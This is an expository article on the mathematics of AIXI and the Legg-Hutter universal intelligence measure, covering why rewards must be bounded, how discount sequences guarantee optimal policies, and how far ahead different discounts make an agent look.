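# Bounded rewards, horizons and discounting in AIXI and universal agents

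## What are AIXI and universal intelligence, and where do rewards and horizons enter?

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal agent that learns about an unknown environment by acting in it and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2000 to describe what an artificially intelligent system should compute if it had unlimited computing power. Universal intelligence, the accompanying measure, gives any agent, human or machine, a single score equal to the reward it can expect across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. Shane Legg and Hutter set it out in full in 2007.

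No program can compute either AIXI or the score exactly, so both serve as ideals. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Legg and Hutter, still treats AIXI as the theoretical upper limit of machine intelligence. Both definitions add up rewards over time, and someone has to decide how large a reward may be and how far into the future to count rewards.

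### The agent and its environment

At each step t, the agent sends an action a_t to the environment, which then returns a percept e_t. The percept consists of an observation o_t, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward r_t. The agent's goal is always to collect reward, but the behavior this requires depends on what the environment rewards. Rewards can be very scarce, as in the chess example in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012), where the agent receives +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times.

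Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, compare rewarding an agent to training an animal. A trainer can't explain a task to a dog in words but can reward the right behaviour, and rewards can teach a machine without language in the same way. One of their examples is a game with two 50-cent coins. In each round the player guesses how many heads will come up (0, 1 or 2) and keeps both coins if the guess is right. The guess is the action, the result of the toss is the observation, and the reward is one dollar or nothing. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time and the other two results a quarter of the time each, so a good agent always guesses 1. If the coins are strongly biased, a good agent notices after some rounds and changes its guess.

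A *history* is the full record of actions and percepts so far, a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 and so on up to the latest percept. A *policy* π gives the next action for every possible history, or a probability for each possible action. An *environment*, written ν or μ, gives the probability ν(e_t | h a_t) of each percept e_t for every history h and next action a_t. Percepts may depend on everything that has happened before, but not on future actions. Much of reinforcement learning assumes instead that the next percept depends only on the current state and action. Here the whole history serves as the state, so no state ever occurs twice (Hutter 2003, *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*).

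The remaining restriction is that some program must be able to calculate the environment's probabilities. Legg and Hutter impose it because nobody could use a computer to test an agent in an environment that no program describes, and because most environments in the unrestricted set would be infinitely complex, with little structure to learn from. Environments can still be random. For example, a program can calculate the probabilities for endless tosses of a fair coin, even though a typical infinite sequence of outcomes is not computable.

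### Weighing environments by simplicity

An agent that does not know its environment has to weigh the possible environments, and observations alone never determine which one is real. Most people expect 10 after 2, 4, 6, 8, but the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 yields the same four numbers and then 58. People prefer 10 because the rule behind it is simpler, which is the principle of Occam's razor.

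Putting the principle into a formula requires a measure of simplicity. The *Kolmogorov complexity* K(x) of a string x is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints x on some fixed universal computer. A trillion zeros have low complexity because a short loop prints them, while a trillion random digits usually have no description much shorter than the digits themselves. Similarly, K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment ν. Switching to a different universal computer changes K by at most a constant, the length of a program that simulates the old computer on the new one. No program computes K exactly, but one can approach it from above by finding shorter and shorter programs.

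Each environment then receives the weight 2^(−K(ν)). Every extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes 13 bits to describe counts for an eighth of one that takes 10. The weights add up to at most 1 and can therefore serve as the agent's initial degrees of belief. The *universal mixture* ξ is the average of all candidate environments under these weights:

ξ(e_1…e_t ‖ a_1…a_t) = Σ_ν 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(e_1…e_t ‖ a_1…a_t)

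The expression after the weight is the probability that ν produces these percepts when the agent takes these actions. AIXI learns only by updating the weights with Bayes' rule. Suppose there are only two candidate environments. The first has weight 3/4 and always gives a reward of 1, while the second has weight 1/4 and gives that reward half the time. Under the mixture, the chance of a reward is 3/4 + 1/8 = 7/8. After one reward, Bayes' rule raises the first environment's weight to 6/7, and the chance of another reward rises to 13/14.

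Some candidate programs eventually stop producing percepts, and no algorithm can separate them from the programs that continue forever. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, therefore admit *semimeasures*, which are probability assignments whose total may be less than one. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give a small example with two possible symbols. The first symbol is 0 with probability 1/4 and 1 with probability 1/4, and the remaining 1/2 is assigned to neither. This missing half can be read as the chance that the interaction ends there. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) interprets missing probability literally, as the probability of death. Wyeth and Hutter think it is just as natural to read it as ignorance about what comes next.

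### The choice rule and the definition of value

AIXI is the policy that does best in the mixture ξ. In the simplest version the agent has a known final step m, and at step t it takes the action

a_t = arg max_{a_t} Σ_{e_t} max_{a_{t+1}} Σ_{e_{t+1}} … max_{a_m} Σ_{e_m} (r_t + … + r_m) · ξ(e_1…e_m ‖ a_1…a_m)

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last factor is the weight that the mixture gives to one complete course of events, including the part that has already happened. In Hutter's 2012 version, this factor is the sum of 2^(−ℓ(q)) over all programs q, of length ℓ(q) bits, that output exactly the percepts e_1…e_m when given the actions a_1…a_m, so programs that contradict the past are excluded. The bracket contains the total reward from now until the end. Each Σ sums over the possible percepts at one step, which together with the last factor gives an average, and each max picks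 the best action at one step. The two alternate because the agent sees e_t before it must choose a_{t+1}, and can adapt. The leading "arg max" returns the best action itself, not the resulting reward that a plain max would return.

It is not enough for an agent to consider only its next reward. Hutter points out in his 2003 introduction that such an agent would play very bad chess, even if the reward also reflected the number of pieces on the board.

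The second version has no final step. It multiplies the reward at step k by a weight γ_k from a *discount sequence*, a list of non-negative weights with a finite total:

a_t = arg max_{a_t} Σ_{e_t} ξ(e_t | h a_t) · [γ_t r_t + max_{a_{t+1}} Σ_{e_{t+1}} ξ(e_{t+1} | h a_t e_t a_{t+1}) · [γ_{t+1} r_{t+1} + …]]

Here ξ(e_t | h a_t) is the mixture's probability for the next percept, given the history h and the action a_t. Each bracket contains the discounted reward of one step plus what the agent can expect afterwards if it keeps choosing well. The usual discount sequence is geometric, γ_k = γ^k, with γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 counts for about 0.42 if it is ten steps ahead and about 0.004 if it is a hundred steps ahead.

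A discount sequence that is 1 up to step m and 0 afterwards reproduces the fixed lifetime, and Leike and Hutter use it to write both cases in one notation. The two formulas still differ because the first counts only interactions that last until step m, while the second counts every reward received before the interaction ends. Leike and Hutter call these the iterative and recursive definitions of value. The definitions agree for probability measures, under which the interaction never ends, but can differ for semimeasures.

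The *tail weight* Γ_t = γ_t + γ_{t+1} + … is the discount weight still to come at step t. The *value* of a policy π in an environment ν, after history h, is the expected discounted reward from now on divided by the tail weight:

V(π, ν, h) = (1/Γ_t) · E[γ_t r_t + γ_{t+1} r_{t+1} + …]

E is the average over everything that may happen when π continues in ν from h. If the interaction stops, the rewards that would have followed count as 0. The thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that the value lies between 0 and 1 if all rewards do. Without the division by Γ_t, the value would shrink as time passes. Under γ = 0.95, an agent that receives a reward of 1 at every step has the same prospects at step 1 and step 100, but its discounted sum falls from 19 to about 0.12. Its value is 1 at both steps. The division never changes which action is best, because Γ_t is the same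 for every action. For a fixed lifetime, the value at the first step is the average reward per step, a special case that *General Discounting versus Average Reward* uses to cover discounted value and average reward with one formula.

Wyeth and Hutter give an example in which missing probability lowers a value. In their "perilous" environment, action 1 gives reward 1 and is safe, while action 2 gives reward 2 but has a one-half chance of ending the interaction each time it is taken. The discount weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, and so on, which sum to 1, so always taking action 1 has value 1. If the agent always takes action 2, it receives the reward at step k only with probability 2^(−k), so the value is 2 · (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3, which is lower despite the larger reward.

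*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) defines AIXI as the optimal policy in the mixture environment, meaning that no other policy achieves a higher value in that environment.

### The Legg-Hutter measure

Legg and Hutter began from an informal definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula for the universal intelligence of a policy π is

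Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over a class of computable environments μ, and V(π, μ) is the value at the start, when the history is empty. Legg and Hutter include only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1 and use no discount sequence, so V is the expected sum of all rewards.

In their examples, an agent that acts at random scores low because it misses even the simplest regularities. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue also scores low. It plays chess extremely well but can do nothing else, and the chess environment has a small weight because describing it takes a fairly long program. A crude learner that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation scores higher than either.

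Looking further ahead also helps. In an environment modelled on a playground slide, an agent at the bottom can rest or climb. Resting at step k earns a reward of 2^(−k−4). Climbing at step k earns nothing, but the agent can then slide down at step k+1 for a reward of 2^(−k−1). An agent that considers only the next reward always rests, even though climbing and then sliding earns more than five times as much as resting for two steps.

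AIXI attains the highest possible universal intelligence score, Υ. Hutter proved in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* that a policy's value in a mixture equals the weighted average of its values in the separate environments. AIXI maximises the value in the mixture, and with weights 2^(−K) that average is Υ. The match is exact only if both sides use the same environments, the same weights and the same way of adding up rewards. The usual definitions differ because AIXI's mixture contains semimeasures and Legg and Hutter's sum does not. A policy with the highest average also need not earn the highest reward in every environment, and Genewein and colleagues stress that other agents can do better than AIXI in particular ones.

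### Three open choices

These formulas define a specific agent or score only after someone chooses the reward interval, the horizon or discount, and the class of environments. Published versions differ on all three.

| Source | Rewards | Horizon or discount | Environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hutter in 2003 | from 0 to some fixed maximum | a finite horizon, length left open | all computable ones |
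| Legg and Hutter | from 0 to 1, with a total of at most 1 | none | computable probability measures that respect the limit on the total |
| Leike and Hutter | from 0 to 1 | any discount sequence with a finite total, including a fixed lifetime | all semimeasures that a program can approximate from below |
| Kim and Lee | from 0 to 1 | geometric in the main text | any countable class, each member with a positive weight |

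Changing the reward interval by multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, does not change the optimal policies if the environment is an ordinary probability measure. With a semimeasure, adding a constant can change them, because it shifts the rewards while the interaction continues but leaves the reward after a break-off at zero. The class of environments depends on what counts as computable, and the weights within it depend on the universal computer used to define K. Hutter considered the choice of computer an unimportant detail, but Genewein and colleagues allow that it may matter in practice.

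Hutter was more concerned about the horizon, which he called "the only significant arbitrariness" in the model in 2003. Legg and Hutter illustrate the problem with two agents. One quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per step and stays with it. The other explores for 80 steps, earning 0.2 per step on average, and then earns 1.0 per step. After 100 steps, the first has about 90 and the second 36. The second draws level at step 640 and leads by 936 to 900 at step 1,000. Which agent is better depends on how much later rewards count. A geometric discount does not remove the problem, because it replaces m with another constant, γ. With γ = 0.95, the effective horizon, the stretch of future steps that holds most of the remaining weight, is about 20 steps.

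In 2003, Hutter did not know whether the choice of horizon would turn out to be a central problem for every AI system that plans, or whether any very large horizon that was simple to describe would do (he suggested 2 to the power 2¹⁶). In 2026, Genewein and colleagues still listed a horizon or discounting scheme among the things one must specify to define AIXI. They held that no trade-off between near and distant reward is uniquely best for tasks without a fixed end.

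## Why must rewards be bounded and their total finite?

AIXI's choice rule assumes that every policy has a definite value and that one of these values is the highest. If the interaction never ends, neither assumption is guaranteed to hold. Undiscounted rewards can add up to infinity, and so can discounted ones if they grow fast enough. Even if every policy has a small finite value, there may be no best policy.

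### Sums that cannot rank policies

An agent that receives a reward of 1 at every step has an infinite total. So does an agent that receives 1/2 at every step, or one that receives nothing for a thousand steps and 1 per step thereafter. The first agent does best, but we can't rank the three by their totals because all are infinite. Negative rewards can also prevent the running total from settling on a value. If the rewards alternate between +1 and −1, the running total alternates between 1 and 0.

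Feinberg's survey *Total Reward Criteria* covers problems in which an agent maximises a sum of rewards. It excludes all these cases by assuming that the positive rewards alone have a finite expected sum, whatever the policy and starting point. The total is then always defined, although it may be minus infinity.

A discount sequence with a finite total keeps the discounted sum of rewards finite only if the rewards do not grow too fast. Suppose step k has weight γ^k, with γ = 0.95, and reward 1.05^k, which grows by 5% per step. Each discounted reward is then 0.9975 times the one before, and the sum is 399. If the reward grows by 6% per step instead, each discounted reward is 1.007 times the one before, and the sum is infinite. If no reward exceeds 1, the discounted sum cannot exceed the total weight Γ_1, which is 19 for this γ.

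### The delay example

The next environment has no best policy, even though every total is finite. At each step the agent either waits or collects. The first time it collects, at step t, it receives t/(t+1), and all other rewards are 0. The possible rewards for collecting are therefore 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and so on. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) uses an environment with the same rewards to compare discounting schemes.

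Without discounting, collecting at step t + 1 is always better than collecting at step t, so no policy that collects is optimal. Never collecting is worse than collecting at any step, because it yields no reward. Policies can have values arbitrarily close to the supremum of 1, but none attains it.

Some policies are nearly optimal, such as collecting at step 99 for 0.99, but AIXI's choice rule doesn't select any of them. At each step t, an agent following the rule compares the reward for collecting now, t/(t+1), with the supremum of what it could get by waiting, which is 1. Waiting looks better at every step, so the agent waits forever and earns 0.

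A final step m gives the problem a solution, which is to collect at the last moment. Hutter described this in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, with payouts of (k−1)/k. As m grows, the best moment moves off without limit, and the limiting policy never collects. Hutter's comment was "Immortal agents are lazy". (A moving horizon does not help, since an agent that always looks two steps ahead also keeps waiting.)

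Discounting makes waiting costly. With γ = 0.95, the payouts are worth the following from the agent's starting point:

| Step of collection | Reward | Discount weight | Discounted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.950 | 0.475 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.903 | 0.602 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.857 | 0.643 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.815 | 0.652 |
| 5 | 0.833 | 0.774 | 0.645 |
| 6 | 0.857 | 0.735 | 0.630 |

The best step is t = 4, for a reward of 0.8. Waiting from step t to step t + 1 increases the discounted reward if γ(t+1)/(t+2) is greater than t/(t+1), which simplifies to (t+1)² < 1/(1−γ). For γ = 0.95 the right-hand side is 20, so waiting helps only up to step 4. For γ = 0.999 the best step is 31, for a reward of about 0.97. The closer γ is to 1, the longer the agent waits, but for every γ below 1 there is a best step.

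This works only because the payouts are bounded. Suppose the environment instead pays t/(t+1) divided by 0.95^t at step t, which is about 167 at step 100. The discount cancels the increase exactly, so the discounted payouts are again 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. Every policy's discounted total is below 1, and again no policy is best.

### Why bounded rewards and summable weights are enough

If the discount weights are summable (have a finite total), rewards lie between 0 and 1, and there are finitely many actions and percepts, an optimal policy exists in every environment that Leike and Hutter consider. For this result they rely on a theorem of Lattimore and Hutter, who prove it by treating policies as points in a space and examining how much the value changes between neighbouring points.

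Lattimore and Hutter define the distance between two policies as e^(−T), where T is the first step at which they choose different actions for some history, so policies that behave alike for longer are closer. Up to any given step, there are only finitely many ways to behave. With two actions and two percepts, for example, 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 different histories can precede one of the first three actions. A policy picks one of two actions for each history, so there are 2²¹, or about two million, ways to behave over the first three steps.

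In any infinite sequence of policies, infinitely many must share the same rule for the first step, because only finitely many such rules exist. Of these, infinitely many also share a rule for the second step, and so on. Together, the shared rules form a complete policy, and some of the policies in the sequence come closer and closer to it. A space in which every sequence has such a limit point is called *compact*.

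Two policies that agree on all steps before t have the same expected rewards up to that point. From step t onwards, each receives a discounted sum between 0 and Γ_t, whatever the environment does. Their values at the start can therefore differ by at most Γ_t/Γ_1. For γ = 0.95, two policies that agree for the first 90 steps differ in value by less than 0.01. Since the weights have a finite total, Γ_t goes to zero as t grows, so policies that agree for long enough have almost the same value. This makes value a continuous function of the policy. The same holds for semimeasures, because an interaction that breaks off gives no further reward, so the discounted sum from step t onwards is still at most Γ_t.

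The last step uses the extreme value theorem, by which a continuous function on a compact space has a maximum. Choose a sequence of policies whose values approach the supremum. Since the policy space is compact, a subsequence converges to a policy π. Since the value function is continuous, the value of π is the limit of the subsequence's values, which is the supremum, so π is optimal.

In the undiscounted delay example, the space of policies is still compact, but value is not a continuous function of the policy. The policies "collect at step 1", "collect at step 2" and so on converge to "never collect", because the nth policy agrees with "never collect" for the first n − 1 steps. Their values rise towards 1, but "never collect" has value 0.

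The finite set of actions matters too, because if an agent could name any positive whole number i and receive 1 − 1/i, there would be no best choice even in a single step. Schäl (1975), in *Conditions for Optimality in Dynamic Programming*, allows infinitely many actions but requires the set of actions to be compact and imposes continuity conditions on rewards and transitions. Without any such restriction, Lattimore and Hutter would instead use policies that come within some small ε of the optimum. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* lists as an open question how far the assumptions can be relaxed while still guaranteeing that such policies exist.

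A finite set of percepts implies bounded rewards, because each percept includes its reward and a finite set of rewards has a largest value. Lattimore and Hutter allow any reward between 0 and 1, but the history and the action determine each reward, so the number of possible histories of a given length stays finite.

### Optimal after every history

The proof above yields a policy that is optimal at the first step. Leike and Hutter ask for one that attains the best possible value after every history, including histories that the policy itself would never produce. A recursion that Kim and Lee state for general discount sequences provides a way to construct it. The value of an action at step t is the average, over the possible next percepts, of

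(γ_t/Γ_t) · r_t + (Γ_{t+1}/Γ_t) · V(next history)

Suppose the agent always takes an action with the highest value, calculated using the best value attainable from the next history. The resulting policy's shortfall from the optimum at step t is at most Γ_{t+1}/Γ_t times the largest shortfall at the next step. Over n steps these factors multiply to Γ_{t+n}/Γ_t, which goes to zero as n grows, so the shortfall must be zero.

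With geometric discounting, each factor is γ. Feinberg describes this as a contraction property, meaning that with bounded rewards and a discount factor below 1, looking one step further ahead shrinks the gap between any two estimates of the value. With γ = 0.95, an initial error of 1 falls below 0.01 after 90 rounds.

Without discounting, the shortfall need not shrink. Schäl relates this to a criterion from Dubins and Savage's theory of gambling, under which an optimal strategy must be both "thrifty" and "equalizing". A thrifty strategy always takes actions that preserve the best attainable value. An equalizing strategy eventually reaches situations where little is left to gain. Waiting forever in the delay example is thrifty because it never gives up the prospect of a payout close to 1, but it isn't equalizing because that payout always stays in the future.

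The compactness argument does not require rewards. Wyeth and Hutter replace the discounted sum with any utility function on whole histories and prove that an optimal policy exists if the function is continuous. Continuity means that a long enough beginning of a history determines its utility to any desired precision. The utility in the undiscounted delay example is not continuous, because after any number of waiting steps its final value could still be 0 or almost 1. With finitely many actions and percepts, a continuous utility function on infinite histories is bounded, again by the extreme value theorem.

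### A condition for weights with an infinite total

Some discount weights do not have a finite total. Economists often use hyperbolic weights, which give a reward at step t the weight 1/(1 + κ(t − k)) when the agent judges it from step k, with κ a positive constant. These add up to infinity, as does a constant weight of 1. To include such cases, Lattimore and Hutter placed a joint condition on the weights and the environment in 2011, their Assumption 7. For every policy π and every step k from which the agent judges its prospects, it requires

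lim_{t→∞} Σ_h P(h | π) · V_k(π, h) = 0

The sum runs over all histories h of t − 1 steps, and P(h | π) is the probability that π leads to h. V_k(π, h) is the expected sum of rewards from step t onwards with the weights used at step k, here not divided by the tail weight. The condition therefore means that the reward a policy can still expect must tend to zero over time. It always holds with summable weights, because the remaining reward is at most Γ_t. With other weights, it limits the rewards the environment can give. By their Theorem 8, an optimal policy exists whenever this condition holds, actions and observations are finite, and rewards lie between 0 and 1.

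The delay example is a counterexample to this theorem. Suppose every reward has weight 1. If a policy collects at step s, its expected reward from step s + 1 onwards is zero. If it never collects, its expected reward is zero at all times, so every policy satisfies the condition. The environment has two actions and needs only one observation, and all rewards lie between 0 and 1. Yet no policy is optimal. Lattimore and Hutter present the same environment a few pages later to show how a moving horizon can go wrong, but they do not test the condition on it.

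The mistake is in the lemma that value is continuous. Lattimore and Hutter take two policies that agree until step t and bound the difference in their values by the sum of their remaining rewards. They then conclude from Assumption 7 that both remaining rewards go to zero as t grows. But the assumption covers only a fixed policy, and a proof of continuity has to compare the first policy with a different second policy for each t. For example, a policy that never collects agrees for t − 1 steps with one that collects at step t, but the second policy's remaining reward is t/(t+1), which approaches 1 as t grows.

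Continuity therefore requires the remaining reward to vanish for all policies at once:

lim_{t→∞} sup_π Σ_h P(h | π) · V_k(π, h) = 0

In the delay example, this supremum is 1 for every t because some policies always still have almost 1 left to collect. The new condition therefore excludes the example.

Lattimore and Hutter (2013) adopt this condition as Assumption 9 in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, the manuscript of the later journal version. Their new proof closes the gap by using the supremum to bound the difference between two policies. The original flaw never affected AIXI with summable weights, because there Γ_t limits the remaining reward of every policy equally.

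The same manuscript describes the uniform condition as necessary to guarantee an optimal policy, but some environments have an optimal policy without it. Suppose the payout is 1/2 no matter when the agent first collects. However long the agent has waited, it can still collect 1/2, so the condition fails, but collecting at step 1 is optimal.

Schäl had already used a uniform condition in 1975, which requires that the highest expected reward any policy can collect between step m + 1 and any later step go to zero as m grows. The condition limits only gains, so it holds automatically if all rewards are zero or negative, however large the losses. A reversed delay example shows why losses are less of a problem. If stopping at step t gives a reward of −1/(t+1) and never stopping gives 0, policies that stop later and later still converge to never stopping, but this time the limit is the best policy.

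### Unbounded utility and the universal mixture

AIXI averages total reward over all computable environments, and this average can be infinite even if the total reward in each environment is finite. De Blanc (2009) proves in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* that this happens for every policy if utility is unbounded in a way that a program can verify.

De Blanc's agent assigns a utility to each infinite sequence of percepts and a positive probability to every computable environment. Some program must compute lower bounds for these probabilities, such as 2^(−i) for the environment that the ith program describes. Finally, utility must be *computably unbounded from above*, meaning that for any number m there is a finite series of percepts from which a program can verify that the utility will exceed m. A discounted sum of non-negative rewards has this property if the discount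 weights are computable and single rewards can be arbitrarily large.

The proof uses environments that ignore the agent's actions. Given a number m, a program can search through finite series of percepts until it finds one with a utility of at least m, which the environment then outputs. Describing this environment requires the search procedure, which has a fixed length, and a description of m, which can be very short even when m is very large. Suppose 200 bits are enough for such an environment with m = 10^(10^10). Its weight is about 6 × 10^(−61), but the weight multiplied by the utility still has about ten billion digits.

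De Blanc needs infinitely many terms that do not shrink, because one huge term does not make a sum infinite. Let B(n) be the largest output of any of the first n programs that halt when run on the input 0. For every computable function f, B(n) exceeds f(n) for infinitely many n. Otherwise, one could write a program whose output exceeds the maximum that B sets for it. Since the lower bounds on the probabilities are computable, utility is at least 1 divided by the environment's probability in infinitely many environments, and each of these contributes at least 1 to the expected utility. The expected utility of every policy is therefore infinite or undefined, and if utility is computably unbounded in both directions, the expected utility is always undefined.

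Experience does not rule out enormous payoffs, because after any history some environments still match that history exactly and then deliver one. Bayes' rule never lowers the probability of an environment that assigned probability 1 to everything observed so far.

*Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) shows that the expected utilities of a computable utility function converge if and only if the function is bounded.

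De Blanc calls a bounded utility function perhaps the simplest remedy and mentions three alternatives: considering fewer environments, choosing an uncomputable utility function, or letting utility depend on something other than percepts. An example of the second is the Kolmogorov complexity of the percepts, which is unbounded but has a finite expected value. De Blanc considers the restriction to percepts perhaps the most questionable assumption in the paper, and compares it to caring only about perceiving one's family and not about the family itself. AIXI as usually defined cannot use any of these three alternatives, because it considers all computable environments, its discount weights are computable, and its rewards are part of its percepts.

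### Rewards that grow within limits

The limit on rewards need not be the same at every step. Suppose that in every environment and under every policy, the reward at step k lies between −b_k and b_k, and that

Σ_k γ_k b_k < ∞

The numbers b_k form an *envelope* that may widen over time. The existence proof still works with the tail γ_t b_t + γ_{t+1} b_{t+1} + … in place of Γ_t. Because rewards may now be negative, the values of two policies that agree before step t can differ by up to twice this tail. De Blanc's divergence cannot occur, because no environment's discounted total exceeds the sum above.

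With γ = 0.95, for example, the limit could be k at step k, because the sum of k · 0.95^k is 380. It could also grow by 5% per step, but not by 6%. The version of the delay example with payouts of t/(t+1) divided by 0.95^t does not qualify, because its weighted payouts approach 1, so their sum is infinite.

An envelope b_k is nevertheless little more general than a fixed interval. Dividing each reward at step k by b_k puts all rewards between −1 and 1. If the weight γ_k is also multiplied by b_k, every product of weight and reward stays the same, and so does every comparison between policies. Growing rewards under one discount sequence are thus equivalent to bounded rewards under another sequence that falls more slowly.

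For a single process, limiting reward growth on average can be enough. *On Dynamic Programming with Unbounded Rewards* (1975) shows that optimal policies exist even when rewards grow without limit from state to state, if there is a bound on the reward in each state and a bound on a weighted average of where the process can go next. The second bound keeps the process from reaching high-reward states too quickly. The universal mixture contains environments in which rewards grow at every computable speed, unless the definition of the class excludes them, so AIXI needs a limit that holds in all of its environments.

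## How far ahead does each discount sequence make an agent look?

With bounded rewards, every summable discount sequence guarantees AIXI an optimal policy, but these policies differ greatly in how far ahead they look. Some sequences keep the agent permanently focused on the next few dozen steps, while others make it look further ahead over time. The usual measure of this is the *effective horizon*, the number of future steps that carry a given share of the remaining discount weight.

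### Measuring the horizon

*General Discounting versus Average Reward* sets the share at one half. This *half-tail horizon* at step k is the smallest h for which

Γ_{k+h} ≤ ½ · Γ_k

With geometric weights, Γ_{k+h}/Γ_k equals γ^h, so the horizon is ln 2 / ln(1/γ), rounded up. For γ = 0.95, this is 13.5 rounded up to 14 steps.

Other papers define the horizon slightly differently. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines H_t(p) as the smallest h for which the weights from step t to step t + h add up to more than a share p of Γ_t. For p = 1/2 and γ = 0.95, H_t(p) is 13, because the sum includes both end points and so has 14 weights. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) defines the horizon as the number of steps needed to cover all but a share ε of the weight. With γ = 0.95, that is 45 steps for ε = 0.1 and 90 for ε = 0.01.

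Legg and Hutter measure the horizon as 1/(1−γ), which is 20 steps for γ = 0.95. This is the tail weight divided by the current weight, Γ_k/γ_k, which *General Discounting versus Average Reward* calls the quasi-horizon. The first 20 steps hold about 64% of the weight, and the first 14 hold about half. Lattimore and Hutter mention a justification for geometric discounting in which the agent cares equally about all rewards while it lives, but dies with probability 1 − γ at each step. If that probability is 5%, the agent's average lifetime is 20 steps and its median lifetime is 14.

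(A few passages give the horizon of a geometric discount as ln(1/γ). That can't be right, since it would be 0.05 steps for γ = 0.95 and would shrink as γ approached 1. The table in *General Discounting versus Average Reward* has the correct formula.)

### Five discount sequences compared

The formulas below follow *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, with values chosen for the lifetime, γ and the exponent. The last three columns give the agent's half-tail horizon at steps 10, 100 and 1,000.

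| Discount | Weight at step k | Tail weight Γ_k | Step 10 | Step 100 | Step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime, m = 1,000 | 1 up to step m, then 0 | m − k + 1 | 496 | 451 | 1 |
| Geometric, γ = 0.95 | 0.95^k | 20 · 0.95^k | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Quadratic | 1/(k(k+1)) | 1/k | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Power, exponent 1.5 | k^(−1.5) | about 2/√k | 29 | 299 | 2,999 |
| Near-harmonic | 1/(k ln² k), from k = 2 | about 1/ln k | 81 | 9,801 | 998,001 |

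The quadratic discount is the easiest to check. Its weight 1/(k(k+1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k+1), so the weights from step k onwards add up to 1/k, because all the other terms cancel. This sum halves when k doubles, so the horizon is exactly k.

A power discount k^(−1−ε) also has a horizon proportional to age, about (2^(1/ε) − 1) · k steps. At ε = 0.5 the horizon is about three times the agent's age, and at ε = 0.1 it is about a thousand times. Harmonic weights, 1/k, have an infinite total. The near-harmonic discount falls just fast enough to keep its total finite, and its horizon grows roughly as the square of the agent's age.

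The weights e^(−√k)/√k decay more slowly than geometric ones but faster than quadratic ones. They give horizons of 5, 15 and 45 steps at the same three ages, so the horizon keeps growing but becomes an ever smaller fraction of the agent's age. For sequences that decay faster than a geometric one, the horizon never exceeds a fixed limit, whatever the agent's age. Kim and Lee use this limit to extend their results beyond geometric discounting.

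The definition of the horizon matters more when the weights fall slowly. Under the quadratic discount at step 100, the next 100 steps hold half of the remaining weight, but it takes 9,900 steps to cover 99% of it. For the near-harmonic discount at step 1,000, the quasi-horizon is about 6,900 steps, while the half-tail horizon is almost a million. A single number is therefore a fairly good description of a geometric discount but a much less informative one when the discount has a long tail.

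### An example: keep or invest

Suppose an agent at step k has one chance to choose between two streams of reward. It can keep 0.5 per step forever, or it can invest, which pays 0 for n steps and then 1 per step forever. (Lattimore and Hutter use a similar environment in a proof about learning.)

Keeping has value 0.5 under every discount. Investing has value Γ_{k+n}/Γ_k, the share of the remaining weight that lies beyond the first n steps. The agent therefore invests if this share is greater than one half, which happens exactly when n is smaller than the half-tail horizon.

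Under γ = 0.95, investing has value 0.95^n. This is 0.513 for n = 13 and 0.488 for n = 14, so the agent invests only if n is at most 13, whatever its age. Under the quadratic discount, the value is k/(k+n), so the agent invests only if n is less than k and is indifferent at n = k. An agent with a fixed lifetime of 1,000 steps accepts a wait of up to 495 steps at step 10, but no wait at step 1,000.

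The safe reward determines which definition of the horizon applies. If the agent can keep 0.9 per step, investing is worthwhile only if more than 90% of the discount weight remains after the wait. The geometric agent then waits at most 2 steps, and the quadratic agent fewer than k/9. If the safe reward is only 0.01, the geometric agent waits up to 89 steps, and the quadratic agent just under 99k. An agent with a "horizon of 14 steps" may therefore wait much longer than 14 steps when the safe reward is small.

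The result also changes if the offer stays open. For n = 100, the geometric agent never invests, although investing would bring more total reward after 200 steps. The quadratic agent would accept a final offer from step 101 onwards, but if it can postpone the decision, it does better to wait until step 241. Waiting one more step gains a reward of 0.5 now and loses a reward of 1 a hundred steps later. Before step 241, the later reward has less than half the weight of the present one, so the agent waits. At step 241 the ratio passes one half, and the agent invests, as it planned from the start because these weights are time-consistent.

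### Is a constant horizon always too short?

*General Discounting versus Average Reward* argues that for every effective horizon there is a task that needs a longer one. A horizon of 5 is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. The investment example gives such a task for every γ below 1. The half-tail horizon is 14 steps at γ = 0.95, 69 at γ = 0.99 and 693 at γ = 0.999. In each case, an agent of any age turns down an investment that takes one horizon to pay off.

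An engineer who knows the task can choose γ to suit it, but a universal agent has to deal with tasks that nobody has specified in advance. Letting γ approach 1 does not solve this, because the limiting policy can perform very badly, as in the delay example. So γ remains as arbitrary a constant as the final step m. Hutter points out that m is not usually known in advance either, since the time people are willing to run an agent often depends on how well it performs.

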